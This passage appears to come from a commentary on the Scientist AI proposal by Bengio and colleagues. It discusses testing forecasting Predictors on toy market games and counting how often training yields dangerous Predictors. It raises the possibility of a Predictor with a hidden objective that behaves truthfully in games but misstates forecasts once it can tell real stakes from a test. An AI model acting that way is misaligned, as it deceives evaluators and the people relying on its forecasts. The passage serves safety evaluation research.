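The toy situations that Bengio and colleagues suggest for training could also serve as tests. Researchers could set up a small market or a coordination game with a known reaction function, ask the Predictor for the whole curve, and publish any number without putting a real company at risk. A Predictor that couldn't find both fixed points in a simple game would be a poor choice for forecasting real markets.

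Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because a hidden objective about real companies gives a predictor no reason to misstate what happens in a game. In Scientist AI, records of what people said include the source and date, which may help the Predictor tell a game from a real market. Toy settings are better at revealing ignorance, or a general bias such as pessimism about confident forecasts, than at revealing an objective that matters only when the stakes are real.

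To help estimate how often training goes wrong by accident, developers could also build a game with a narrow bump like the startup's, train many Predictors from different random starting points, and count how many lose the optimistic fixed point and how many lose the pessimistic one. They could then check whether training had made one kind of error more common than it was at the start. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar search for dangerous Predictors with nearly equal losses, and say that finding many would refute their claim that such Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. If 1,000 training runs produced no dangerous Predictor, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, far above the rates their argument relies on.
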